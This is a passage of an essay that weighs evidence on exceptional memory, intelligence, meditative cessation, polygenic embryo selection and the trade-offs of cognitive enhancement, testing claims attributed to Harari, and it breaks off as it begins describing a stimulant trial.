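At 34, a woman known as AJ wrote to researchers in California about her memory, which she called "non-stop, uncontrollable and totally exhausting". Given a date, she could say what had happened to her that day. The researchers described her in 2006, and psychologists now call the ability highly superior autobiographical memory (HSAM). *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, a review by Talbot, Convertino and colleagues (2024), reports that scientists have since identified almost a hundred more people who have it.

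Many people who heard about AJ's case believed they had the same ability. LePort, Mattfeld and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral and neuroanatomical investigation of Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, gave 115 of them a telephone quiz about public events and their dates. Most did no better than ordinary people. Those who scored at least 50% took a harder quiz, in which a computer picked ten random dates from their lives since the age of 15. For each date, they had to name the day of the week, a news event from around that time and something they had done. Eleven of those who passed, including AJ, came to the laboratory.

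| Test | HSAM group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Public events and dates | 56.5% | 12.9% |
| Day of the week for random dates | 97% | 14.6% |
| Checkable details recalled from five personal events | 33.9 | 11.3 |
| Names matched to 14 new faces (out of 28 points) | 9.7 | 4.8 |
| Repeating digits in order | 11.9 | 10.8 |
| Learning word pairs (out of 8) | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Obsessional symptoms (out of 30) | 8.1 | 5.2 |

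The team chose the HSAM group for its results on the two quizzes, so the large gaps in the top two rows were inevitable. The comparison group named the right weekday about one time in seven, the rate expected from guessing. The other rows are more informative. The HSAM group recalled about three times as many checkable details of personal events, such as their first day at university, as ordinary people did, and almost every detail the researchers could check was correct. But the small differences on digits and word pairs could easily be due to chance. The HSAM participants also said that the answers came to them without any technique like S.'s.

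S. could learn lines in a language he did not know, but his own life seemed hazy to him. People with HSAM can recall an ordinary Tuesday from decades ago, but learn word pairs about as well as anyone else. So what people call a good memory includes at least two abilities, and someone can be exceptional at one but not the other. A drug company that tested a memory pill only with word lists would not find out whether the pill helped people remember their lives.

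People with highly superior autobiographical memory (HSAM) seem to have an advantage because they forget less. LePort, Stark and colleagues (2016), in *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory*, asked people about events from a week, a month, a year and ten years earlier. The HSAM group recalled no more events from the previous week than the comparison group did, but it recalled more from the earlier times.

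The HSAM group's obsessional symptoms may be a side effect of the ability. Nine of the eleven people in the 2012 study said they hoarded things, needed strict order around them or avoided germs. The difference in obsessional scores only just reached statistical significance, and it was one of thirteen measures, so the result could have been due to chance. The later study makes that less likely. Talbot and colleagues report that its 30 HSAM participants scored about the same as patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder on a longer questionnaire, although some of them may also have been in the first study. Other people with HSAM show no such symptoms, including a man who still passed the memory tests at 80.

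The way researchers find these people may strengthen the link. Most of the points in the first quiz are for dates and days of the week, so a person who remembered every day vividly but ignored the calendar would fail it. People who like putting things in order may therefore do better. It is also unclear whether obsessional habits improve memory. The 2016 study found that they were associated with more consistent recall, but a brain-imaging study of eight people, described by Talbot and colleagues, found no relationship between these habits and the speed or detail of recall.

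AJ's exhaustion is not typical. The eleven participants in LePort's study rated their ability 8.4 on average, on a scale from 1 (negative) to 10 (positive). They said their memories were only mildly intrusive and did not make it hard to concentrate or plan. If researchers had studied only AJ, who wrote to them because her memory troubled her, they might have assumed that her distress was part of the condition.

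### False memories in people with superior memory

People with HSAM remember a great deal about their lives, and very accurately. In *False memories in highly superior autobiographical memory individuals*, Patihis, Frenda and colleagues (2013) tested whether their memory is something like a recording, comparing 20 of them with 38 other people of similar age and sex.

In one task, participants saw lists of related words. A typical list of this kind contains "bed", "rest" and "nap" but not "sleep", and many people later remember seeing "sleep". Both groups wrongly recognised about 70% of these missing words, but only about a fifth to a quarter of unrelated words.

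In another task, both groups looked at photographs of two thefts and then read descriptions that contained six false details. When later asked what the photographs had shown, the HSAM group chose an average of 2.65 of the false details and the comparison group 1.92. People with HSAM also scored higher on questionnaires about becoming absorbed in experiences and having vivid fantasies. After the researchers controlled for these traits, the difference in false details chosen was no longer statistically significant.

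The researchers also told participants, falsely, that there was film of United Airlines flight 93 crashing on 11 September 2001. On a questionnaire, 20% of the HSAM group and 29% of the others said they had seen it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This test is closer to everyday memory than a word list is, though a news report is still less personal than an event in one's own life, such as a wedding.

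These results suggest that even people with HSAM reconstruct the past when they recall it, and that what they learn later can change what they remember. They are usually right about their own lives, perhaps because they retain so much and their memories absorb little false information. An enhancement might therefore help people remember far more without making them any harder to mislead. Doctors or courts would be wrong to trust such a person's memory completely.

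### High intelligence and mental illness

Some researchers have argued that very intelligent people are more prone to mental illness. Karpinski and colleagues (2018) surveyed 3,715 members of American Mensa, a society for people who scored in the top 2% on an intelligence test. They reported that high intelligence was a risk factor for mood disorders, neurodevelopmental disorders and immune diseases.

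Williams, Peyre and colleagues (2022), in *High intelligence is not associated with a greater propensity for mental health disorders*, reached a different conclusion from UK Biobank, a database of more than 500,000 volunteers who joined between the ages of 40 and 69, many of whom took cognitive tests. The team compared 16,137 people whose general intelligence was at least two standard deviations above the British average with 236,273 who were within two standard deviations of it. The highly intelligent group had 31% lower odds of general anxiety and 33% lower odds of post-traumatic stress disorder. The two groups did not differ significantly in any other mental disorder. The highly intelligent group did have more allergies, as the Mensa members had, and almost twice the odds of being short-sighted.

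Recruitment could explain the disagreement about mental illness. Williams and colleagues point out that children often take an intelligence test because a parent or teacher has noticed a problem, and that Mensa members have also chosen to join. To see how strong the effect could be, suppose that 10% of people have some disorder, whatever their intelligence. Among 1,000 highly intelligent people, 100 have it. If half of those 100 take an intelligence test, but only a tenth of the other 900 do, then 50 people with the disorder and 90 without it will have scores that qualify them for Mensa. Of these 140 people, 36% have the disorder, although intelligence has nothing to do with it. In general,

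odds of illness among recruits = odds of illness in the whole group × (recruitment rate of the ill ÷ recruitment rate of the healthy).

In the example, people with the disorder are five times as likely to take the test, so the odds of finding it are five times too high. A larger survey of the same society would reduce random error but leave this bias unchanged.

UK Biobank is also biased, because its volunteers are healthier than most British people. Williams and colleagues say this should not affect their comparison, since they used the same criteria for both groups. According to the formula, the bias cancels out only if illness discourages highly intelligent people from volunteering as much as it discourages others. Some illnesses are also too rare in the database to support a conclusion. *A cross-disorder PRS-pheWAS of 5 major psychiatric disorders in UK Biobank*, a genetic study of 334,976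 of the volunteers, found only 132 who reported schizophrenia and 439 who reported bipolar disorder.

*Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders* supports the same conclusion without relying on volunteers. It covered a whole population of men and the diagnoses they received in primary care. The higher a man's cognitive ability, the lower his risk of a mental disorder, with no sign of a rise among the most able. This was true even between brothers, so family background is unlikely to explain the pattern.

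Bipolar disorder may be an exception. In the same study, its link with ability was weaker than that of other disorders. The review *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents* describes two long-term studies, one from New Zealand and one from Sweden, in which people of high ability were more likely to develop it. The reviewers advise caution because neither study looked specifically at gifted children.

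This is good evidence against a general trade-off between intelligence and mental health, at least within the range that people reach naturally. But it doesn't follow that raising people's intelligence would protect them from anxiety. The highly intelligent volunteers were also less likely to report childhood abuse, which might harm both test scores and mental health. If so, a drug that improved the scores would leave the harm to mental health in place.

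### Pure awareness and the cessation of experience

Researchers can score memory and intelligence, but unusual states of consciousness are harder to study because researchers depend on what people say about them. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger's book *The Elephant and the Blind* (2024) is about "pure awareness", a state in which people say they were awake and aware, but not of anything in particular. The book draws on more than 500 reports he collected and a survey of meditators in 57 countries.

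Similar descriptions from so many places suggest that the state is not just one person's imagination. But the respondents chose to answer a survey about pure awareness, and many had learned from teachers or books how to describe it, so some of the agreement may come from shared teaching. The survey also cannot show how common the state is. Its reports are all memories, and if people really had no thoughts during the state, they must have put it into words afterward.

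Brain recordings provide a second kind of evidence. *Decreased electrophysiological activity represents the conscious state of emptiness in meditation* (Hinterberger, Schmidt and colleagues, 2014) reports recordings of the brain waves of 50 people with varying experience of meditation. When they aimed for "thoughtless emptiness", their brains' electrical activity decreased, although they were supposed to remain fully conscious.

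Some advanced meditators claim that their experience can stop altogether, which researchers call cessation. Much of the evidence comes from very few people. In *Neurophenomenological Investigation of Mindfulness Meditation "Cessation" Experiences Using EEG Network Analysis* (2024), van Lutterveld, Chowdhury and colleagues repeatedly recorded a single expert. *Brain criticality and advanced meditation "cessation" events* (2026) is also a case study. Many recordings of one person can show that a pattern is reliable in that person, but not that others share it.

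For *Endogenous suspension of phenomenal consciousness during extended cessation* (2026), Yang, Kadambi and colleagues scanned three men, aged 32, 46 and 66, who said they could enter a longer cessation at will. By their own estimates, they had meditated for at least 15,000, 9,000 and 35,000 hours. Each man did three sessions of about fifteen minutes, pressing a button as he began to enter the state and again when he came out. The team discarded the data from the minute after the first press and the minute before the second. For comparison, the men silently recalled the past week or counted down from 10,000 in fives.

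Yang's team measured how closely the signals in neighbouring points of the brain rose and fell together. During cessation, this local synchrony was higher in sensory areas of the cortex and in parts of the brainstem that handle signals from inside the body. It was lower in areas that combine several kinds of information. The team concludes that experience can cease without the whole brain shutting down. That may be true, but the team also warns, in the paper's methods section, that local synchrony does not measure how active a region is. The comparison tasks also involved inner speech, so part of the difference may come from the absence of inner speech during cessation. And the men always did the cessation sessions last, when they may have been tired.

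Scans of this kind can't establish that experience had stopped. The men reported afterwards that there had been none, but someone who had an experience and formed no memory of it would say the same. Patients under some sedatives talk to their doctors and later remember nothing. The men had also decided beforehand to come out of the state after about fifteen minutes, yet they supposedly had no experience of time passing while in it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how the intention works. The brain might keep time without consciousness, as it seems to when people wake just before an alarm, or some awareness might have remained.

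### Whether science has neglected exceptional minds

Psychologists have measured intelligence in very large numbers of people, including thousands at the top of the scale, so Harari's contrast between well-studied illness and unexplored states beyond the norm is wrong about intelligence. Illness is also less well understood than he suggests, if researchers still cannot say whether very intelligent people are more likely to have bipolar disorder.

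He is closer to the truth about memory, where exceptional ability has been little studied. Talbot and colleagues found only twenty papers on HSAM up to early 2023, eight of them about a single person. Someone with a similar memory was described in the nineteenth century, but systematic research began only after AJ wrote her letter. Standard tests add to the neglect because they can miss exceptional memory. On one test of memory for a story, the HSAM group averaged 14.5 points out of 15 and ordinary people 13.4. LePort and colleagues explain that the test was meant to detect poor memory in patients. It leaves almost no room to score above normal, so it could not reveal an exceptional memory or the effect of a drug that produced one.

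Research on meditation is even thinner, since Yang's study of three men was the first brain study of extended cessation. But psychiatric researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard Medical School co-wrote it, which suggests that the Western disdain Harari describes for people who seek extraordinary states is weakening, at least in some hospitals.

### Lifelong abilities and added ones

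An enhancement would give an ability to someone whose mind had developed without it. People with HSAM noticed their unusual memory at about age ten, on average, so they grew up with it. Talbot, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Inhibitory Control Processes in Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, suggest that they may also be unusually good at keeping memories out of consciousness, which would stop the past from overwhelming them. This is only a hypothesis, tested on one person with HSAM. If it is right, a drug that gave an adult this kind of memory without that control might cause the exhaustion that AJ described. People with HSAM rate their memory highly, but they have never lived with an ordinary one, so their ratings would not predict how that adult felt.

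Engineers cannot yet copy a design from brain scans. LePort's team found nine regions that differed in people with HSAM, but could not tell whether the differences caused the memory or resulted from it. Going over dates for decades may itself change a person's brain.

The meditators are a closer parallel to enhancement because they changed their own minds deliberately. But they did so over thousands of hours and could have stopped if they disliked the results. People who gave up, or whom the practice harmed, would not have been in the brain-scan studies. A device that produced the same state in an afternoon would also affect people who would have quit meditating.

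## Predicting minds beyond the range ever observed

Scientists can test people with exceptional memories, but some proposed enhancements would create minds unlike any that have existed. Scientists could predict what those minds would be like only by extrapolating, which means applying a rule learned from ordinary people outside the range of cases it came from. Selecting embryos for intelligence is a good example because the rule is a formula and one can see where the evidence for it stops.

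### The gain from choosing the best of several embryos

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos but want one child. A laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo, read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score for a trait. The score adds up thousands of genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly it was associated with the trait in a large study of other people. Parents could then choose to implant the embryo with the highest score for intelligence.

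Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, worked out how much they would gain compared with an average embryo of theirs. Their model leads to a short formula:

expected gain in IQ points = *i*(*n*) × 15 × √*R*² / √2.

Here *n* is the number of embryos and 15 is the standard deviation (SD) of IQ. *R*² is the share of the variance in IQ that the score predicts, from 0 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one. The factor *i*(*n*) is the average number of SDs by which the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve exceeds the mean. It is 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten.

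The rest of the formula gives the spread of scores within one family. Converted to IQ points, the scores of unrelated people have a standard deviation of 15 × √*R*². Siblings differ less, because they get their genes from the same two parents. In the model, half of the variance in scores lies between families and half between siblings, so the standard deviation among siblings is 15 × √*R*² / √2.

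With ten embryos and an *R*² of 0.10, the standard deviation of predicted scores within a family is 15 × 0.316 / 1.414, or 3.35 points. The best of the ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the family's mean, or about 5 points.

| Embryos | *i*(*n*) | Gain if *R*² = 0.043 | Gain if *R*² = 0.10 | Gain if *R*² = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 8.7 |
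| 10 | 1.54 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.5 | 8.4 | 18.8 |

Choosing from a hundred embryos instead of ten raises the gain by about 60%, while using a score that explains five times as much of the variance more than doubles it.

The formula holds only if the effects of the variants simply add up and the scores follow a bell curve. It also requires that the parents are no more alike genetically than strangers, that the score predicts differences between siblings as well as it does between unrelated people, and that the chosen embryo becomes a baby. These last three conditions often fail, and each failure reduces the real gain.

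The score that Karavani and colleagues used explained 4.3% of the variance in IQ among 919 young Greek men. They paired the men's genomes at random on a computer, simulated offspring for each pair and picked the one with the highest score. The average gain was about 3 IQ points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five, which is a typical number for one round of IVF. The formula therefore overestimates the gain only slightly.

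An average gain is a poor guide to how a particular child will turn out. Suppose a better score explained 15% of the variance in IQ, and the score and the parents' own IQs together captured everything heritable. Karavani and colleagues calculate that if average parents chose the highest-scoring of ten embryos, the child's IQ would average 106 but could easily fall anywhere from 88 to 125. About one child in four would have an IQ below 100. The team also looked at height, which scores predict much better, in 28 real families with about ten grown children each. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven of the families. In five, that child was shorter than the family's average.

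### Estimates from a company and from outsiders

Recent estimates of the gain differ mainly because people disagree about *R*². According to a reader's comment at Aporia Magazine, an online tool from Herasight, a company that sells embryo scores, shows a gain of about 7 points for the best of ten embryos. By the formula, a gain that large would require a score that explains about 18% of the variance in IQ.

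A critic's essay, The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, simulates 100 families choosing among ten embryos. It uses a lower within-family heritability, 14%, which is the share of variance within families that comes from genes. If that figure is right for intelligence, the formula gives a gain of about 6 points even with a perfect polygenic score, and real scores are far from perfect. The company's 7 points would then be too high, unless its score captures genetic effects that the 14% leaves out.

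Accuracy within families matters because parents are choosing between siblings. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* explains that a score works for unrelated people partly because it predicts what their parents were like, and therefore the homes they grew up in. Siblings share their parents, so this part of the score doesn't help tell them apart.

The embryo with the highest score may also never become a child. Gwern Branwen's web essay *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that choosing among ten embryos with the best polygenic score of 2016 would gain about 3 IQ points. Branwen then modelled how IVF patients lose embryos to abnormalities, freezing, failed implantation and miscarriage, and the expected gain fell to 0.39 points for one group of patients and 0.68 for another.

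Nobody has yet been able to compare these predictions with adults who were selected as embryos. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, the company Genomic Prediction announced the first baby chosen by polygenic score in 2021. The review *Foretelling the Future* (2025) calls the practice experimental and notes that most of the data come from modelling. Professional societies have warned that it is not ready for clinics, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* (2026). *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* (2026), an independent test on actual embryos, found that embryos from the same couple usually differed only modestly in their breast cancer scores.

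The independent evidence therefore supports a gain of at most a few points from a single round of selection. Even the company's figure is less than half a standard deviation. A child with 7 extra points would be well within the range of people psychologists have tested, so predicting that child's mind requires almost no extrapolation.

### Repeated selection

Repeating the process could take the prediction much further. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) developed an idea that, according to the EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection*, Shulman first described in 2009. A laboratory would score a batch of embryos, take stem cells from the best ones, turn these cells into eggs and sperm, combine them into new embryos and start again, with no child born until after the final round. Shulman and Bostrom expected the eggs and sperm to mature in six months or less.

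The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) explains some of Shulman and Bostrom's numbers. They put the standard deviation of IQ among siblings at 7.5 points, so the best of ten embryos would be 11.5 points above average, which matches the formula with an *R*² of 0.50. As Karavani and colleagues point out, Shulman and Bostrom assumed a score that captured all heritable differences, which no existing score comes close to doing.

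Eleven rounds at 11.5 points each would add about 127 points. The real total would be smaller, because selection reduces the genetic variation available to later rounds. Once every embryo carries the favourable version of a variant, selecting for it adds nothing more. So 130 points is best treated as an upper limit. The programme would also risk inbreeding, which Shulman and Bostrom would avoid by starting with many donors or by giving up some of the gain to remove harmful variants. The main technical obstacle is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells, which the whole scheme depends on.

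A gain of 130 IQ points is about 8.7 standard deviations. If IQ followed a bell curve that far out, about one person in 600 quadrillion would be at least 130 points above average, but only about a hundred billion people have ever been born. *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, mentions the possibility of a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

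It is unclear what an IQ of 230 would mean. An IQ score measures how someone did compared with other people of the same age, and there is nobody to compare such a person with. The number is a sum of genetic weights converted into IQ points. A person with that sum might solve problems that no one else can, or might be no cleverer than the cleverest people alive.

### Curves that agree about ordinary people

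A rule can fit everyone who has ever lived and still fail at 8.7 standard deviations. Suppose, as an invented example, that raising intelligence by *z* standard deviations lowers some other trait, such as patience, by 0.02*z*² standard deviations. At *z* = 2 the drop is 0.08 SD, which would move an average person to the 47th percentile of patience. A study of 500 people would detect such a slight curve only about one time in ten. At *z* = 8.7 the drop is 1.5 SD, which would move the same person to the 7th percentile.

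A much larger study could detect the cost, but it would still have trouble predicting how the curve continues. Here are three invented costs that are identical at *z* = 2:

| Cost in SD | *z* = 1 | *z* = 2 | *z* = 3 | *z* = 8.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04*z* | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 0.02*z*² | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 1.5 |
| 0.01*z*³ | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 6.6 |

Between average intelligence and *z* = 2, where nearly all above-average people are, the three curves never differ by more than about 0.03 SD. At *z* = 8.7, their predictions range from a slight loss of patience to practically no patience at all. An enormous sample might rule out two of these curves, but it could not rule out a loss that begins only at *z* = 7, because there is nobody at that level to study.

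Benefits are just as uncertain. Patience might equally rise with intelligence, slowly at first and then steeply. The arithmetic undermines confident predictions of either harm or benefit. Williams and colleagues found no general rise in mental illness among UK Biobank volunteers at least two standard deviations above average in intelligence. This is reassuring about *z* = 2 or 3 but is little evidence about *z* = 8.7.

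Parents or laboratories could try to protect patience by selecting for it too. Karavani and colleagues show that selecting equally for *T* unrelated traits shrinks the gain in each by a factor of √*T*, so selecting for four traits halves the gain in intelligence. Selection could also protect only traits that someone has already measured in very large numbers of people. A laboratory could account for known side effects, such as a genetic correlation between higher IQ and the risk of anorexia and autism.

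### Scores lose accuracy far from the people studied

Polygenic scores already fail in a similar way among living people. *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum* (Ding, Hou and colleagues, 2023) measured this failure using scores for 84 traits, built from 371,018 UK Biobank volunteers labelled as white British. The study applied the scores to 36,778 people in a Los Angeles biobank and calculated each person's genetic distance, which is how far their DNA is from the centre of the British group.

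The further away people were, the less accurate their scores. Averaged over the 84 traits, the correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.95, where −1 would mean a perfectly straight decline. Accuracy declined gradually within and across populations. Among people of European ancestry, it was 14% lower in the most distant tenth than in the closest tenth. Scores for the closest tenth of Hispanic Latino participants were about as accurate as those for the most distant tenth of people of European ancestry.

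Ding and colleagues calculated these accuracies from a model in which each variant has the same effect in everyone, so the true accuracies are probably lower. They also checked the model against people's measured heights, and the height score did become less accurate with distance.

For 30 of the 84 traits, the score and the trait moved in opposite directions as genetic distance increased. People further from the British group had slightly more years of education, for example, but lower scores for education. In Los Angeles, average counts of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, fell with distance while the scores rose. This was partly because the scores left out a variant strongly associated with neutrophil counts. The variant is common in people of African ancestry but rare among white British people, and the training data did not include it.

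Genetic distance is different from distance along a scale of ability. A person of Nigerian ancestry is genetically far from the British group, but that does not make their mind unusual. The scores also fail partly for technical reasons. Many variants in a score have no effect themselves but are markers for a nearby variant that does have one, because people usually inherit the two together. Populations differ in which variants are inherited together and in how common each variant is. In *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) found that these two differences explain 70–80% of the accuracy lost in people of African ancestry for traits such as body mass index. So most of the loss is not evidence that genes work differently in different people.

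Repeated selection would run into the same technical problem, however. Each round reshuffles the DNA, so markers gradually become separated from the variants they stand for. Ding and colleagues cite simulations of dairy breeding in which scores became less accurate over generations. Geneticists can restore accuracy for living populations by studying more varied people, but they cannot study people 8.7 standard deviations above average because none exist.

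### Chickens bred far beyond their ancestors

The best reply to doubts about extrapolation is that animal breeders have gone much further than this with other traits. *Managing broiler production challenges at high altitude* compares broilers, which are chickens raised for meat, representing the breeds of 1957 and 2005. At 56 days old, the 1957 bird weighed 0.90 kg and the 2005 bird 4.20 kg, more than four and a half times as much. The 2005 bird also needed about a third less feed per gram gained. According to *Impacts of genetic selection on satellite cell function in poultry*, breast muscle makes up nearly 18% of a modern broiler's body at five weeks, compared with about 9% in a line that has not been selected since the 1950s.

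If the weights of the 1957 birds had a standard deviation of 15% of their average (an assumed figure), the 2005 bird was about 24 standard deviations heavier. No chicken in 1957 could have weighed nearly that much. Selection worked far outside the observed range, and the breeders did not need a complete theory of the chicken, because they could keep choosing birds that grew fast. The same may be true of intelligence, which also depends on very many variants with small effects. This makes Harari's claim that re-engineered minds are beyond all prediction look weaker.

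But the breeders' success also harmed the birds. Their muscles grew faster than the heart and lungs that supply them with oxygen. This makes the birds prone to ascites, in which the heart struggles to pump blood through the lungs and fluid collects in the belly. In one comparison of two strains, the one that gained more weight also had more deaths from ascites. However, *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* (2026) cautions that rapid growth does not inevitably cause the heart and circulation to fail.

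With the broiler chicken, people improved one part of a living creature and unbalanced the rest. Harari's picture of the mind as an ecosystem lacked such an example, though this one concerns bodies rather than minds.

The breeders also had advantages that repeated embryo selection would lack. They raised every generation of birds before breeding the next, so they could see which ones were lame or short of breath. They extended the observed range a little at a time and never had to predict the bird of 2005 from the bird of 1957. A laboratory that ran eleven rounds of selection in dishes would see only scores. If a harmful side effect appeared in the third round, nobody would find out until the children born after the eleventh had grown up.

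Growth and deaths from ascites are also easier to measure than a loss of patience or curiosity. *Artificial selection for improved energy efficiency is reaching its limits* reports that fast-growing broilers reach slaughter weight at 34 to 35 days. Farmers can therefore tolerate weaknesses that would be disastrous in an animal meant to live for years, let alone in a person, who might have to live with a side effect for eighty years.

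Breeders are also approaching a limit. The same analysis estimates that broilers growing as fast as their biology appears to allow would reach slaughter weight only 1.2 days sooner. Intelligence may also have a limit, and the formula for embryo selection does not indicate where it is.

The breeding record therefore supports changing minds in small steps and studying the results of each. A cautious programme could select once, wait for the children to grow up, test them for losses as well as gains, and recalculate the scores before selecting again. Eleven rounds would take 275 years at 25 years per generation, but less than six years in the laboratory at six months per round. That speed is the main attraction of repeated selection.

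## Trade-offs found when minds are enhanced

Researchers can watch for side effects in enhancements that people already use. For example, they can give a volunteer a stimulant one week and a placebo the next, then compare the scores. Such experiments test Harari's premise that mental capacities depend on one another, which he supported only with an analogy. If they do, some gains should come with trade-offs, meaning losses in another ability or state. Several experiments have found such losses, though often in very few people. Evolutionary theory also gives a reason to expect them.

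### Why evolution has not already made the improvement

People differ in memory and attention, partly because of their genes, so natural selection has had many chances to improve both. If a slight change in brain chemistry would give everyone a better memory with no drawbacks, it is odd that humans don't already have it. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) turns this puzzle into a test called the evolutionary optimality challenge. Anyone who proposes an enhancement has to explain why humans have not already evolved to be that way, and should suspect a hidden drawback if they can't.

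A good explanation may be that circumstances have changed. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, or about 60% in newborn babies. When food was scarce, a brain that needed more energy could have been fatal. The width of the birth canal also limited the size of a baby's head. In rich countries, food is now plentiful and surgeons can deliver babies by caesarean section, so the benefits of a treatment that slightly increased brain growth in the womb might now outweigh its harms.

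People may also want something that natural selection does not favour. Contraception, for example, reduces the number of descendants a person leaves. Bostrom and Sandberg also imagine a drug that makes people more compassionate. A very compassionate hunter-gatherer might have spared enemies who later came back, or given away food he needed. Selection could therefore have kept compassion below the level that would be best for everyone. The drug might benefit society even if it made its users easier to exploit.

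Evolution could not produce some improvements. No animal could grow a silicon chip, and the appendix may persist because natural selection works in small steps and a slightly smaller appendix becomes infected more easily, even if having none would be better. Other improvements have had too little time to spread. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a calculation in which a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years, to go from 0.01% of a population to half of it. The ability to digest milk in adulthood has been spreading for only 5,000 to 10,000 years, and many people still lack it, though they can get the same benefit from a lactase pill.

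An enhancement that passes this test may still be unsafe, since a drug can damage the liver for reasons that have nothing to do with evolution. The test also requires some knowledge of what a trait is for. It is easy to invent an explanation based on life on the savannah, but such explanations are hard to check. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) advise caution about caffeine and modafinil, a narcolepsy drug that keeps people awake, because sleep does more than save energy and scientists don't fully understand what else it does.

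I find the test more useful as a guide to where a loss might be.

Someone developing a drug for concentration should ask what distraction was good for. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that it helped people notice predators at the edge of their vision. Today it might help a driver notice a cyclist, so a trial of the drug should test whether people still notice things in their peripheral vision.

Larger changes bring a further difficulty, because the parts of the brain evolved together and natural selection has tested them only in combination. A brain that copes with one change may cope less well with a second, because the first has already taken it outside the conditions it evolved in. Williams syndrome, in which a small stretch of chromosome 7 is missing, suggests what can happen when the brain's proportions change. People with the syndrome are unusually sociable, show little fear of strangers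 as children, and talk much better than they do arithmetic or judge shapes. Their frontal lobes are relatively spared while regions further back are smaller, so frontal signals may have too much influence. Practice could also explain the talking, since children practise what they are good at, but it would hardly explain the lack of fear. Still, brains can adapt to drastic change, as when a patient relearns to speak after a stroke.

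### When two abilities share a budget

*The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* (Colzato, Hommel and Beste, 2020) gives a more direct reason to expect losses. Brain networks compete for limited resources, so if an enhancement gives more to one function, another must get less. In the strictest form of this argument, called the net zero-sum framework, every gain has an equal loss elsewhere.

Suppose two abilities, A and B, share a fixed budget of one unit of some resource, and the score in each is the square root of its share. Each equal addition to an ability's share then raises its score by less than the one before.

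| Share given to A | Score in A | Score in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1.34 |

If evolution has produced an even split between A and B, a drug that raises A's share to 0.8 adds 0.19 to A and takes 0.26 from B. The loss is larger than the gain, and it grows as the drug raises A's share further.

This result assumes a fixed budget. If the resource is energy, a well-fed person may be able to supply more, and with 1.3 units A could get 0.8 and B could still get 0.5. The result also assumes that the two abilities matter equally. A proofreader who needs A far more than B might reasonably accept the loss in B.

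The trade-off between persistence and flexibility, which Colzato and colleagues describe, is a better example than energy. Persistence means keeping to one goal and ignoring everything else, while flexibility means noticing other possibilities and switching to them. A person can't ignore and notice the same distraction at once, however much energy the brain has. A drug that makes people better at ignoring things should therefore make them worse at noticing them.

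### The same dose in different people

A drug may also help one person and harm another. Dopamine is a neurotransmitter, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells, and it affects working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it. Too little dopamine impairs performance, and so does too much. A graph of performance against dopamine therefore looks like an upside-down U, and the simplest formula for one is

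*P* = *P*max − *k*(*d* − *d*\*)².

Here *P* is performance, *P*max is its maximum, *d* is the person's dopamine level, *d*\* is the level at which performance is best, and *k* sets how quickly performance falls as *d* moves away from *d*\*. Suppose *P*max is 100, *k* is 1, *d*\* is 10 and a pill adds 4 units of dopamine.

| Person | Level before | Score before | Level after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
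| Anna | 6 | 84 | 10 | 100 |
| Clara | 8 | 96 | 12 | 96 |
| Ben | 10 | 100 | 14 | 84 |

Anna gains 16 points, Ben loses 16 and Clara stays where she was. A trial that averaged their results would find that the pill did nothing. In general, a dose Δ changes the score by

*k*Δ[2(*d*\* − *d*) − Δ],

so it helps only people who are short of the best level by more than half the dose. Anna would gain nothing from two pills, because they would take her from 6 to 14, where her score is 84 again.

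Colzato and colleagues describe evidence for such a curve from a brainstorming task. They use blink rate as a rough sign of dopamine activity in the striatum, a region deep in the brain. People who blinked at a medium rate did better than those who blinked rarely or often. Putting people in a good mood, which probably raises dopamine, helped those who blinked rarely but not those who blinked at a medium rate. The review also reports that amphetamine helps people who start with low scores and impairs those who start with high ones.

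Blinking and mood are indirect measures of dopamine, and brainstorming is a different ability from working memory. The curve can also explain either result after the fact, because a researcher can say that a person helped by a drug had too little dopamine and a person harmed by it had too much. To test the theory, researchers have to estimate each person's dopamine level before giving the drug. They also need a placebo, because people who score badly once tend to do better the next time without any drug.

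### Stimulants and a knapsack puzzle

In *Not so smart?* (2023), Bowman, Coghill and colleagues tested three drugs that some students and employees take in the hope of working better: methylphenidate (best known as Ritalin), dextroamphetamine and modafinil. Forty healthy people aged 18 to 35 came to the laboratory four times, at least a week apart. Each time they swallowed an identical white capsule containing one of the drugs or a placebo, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which. After 90 minutes, the participants started on a set of puzzles.

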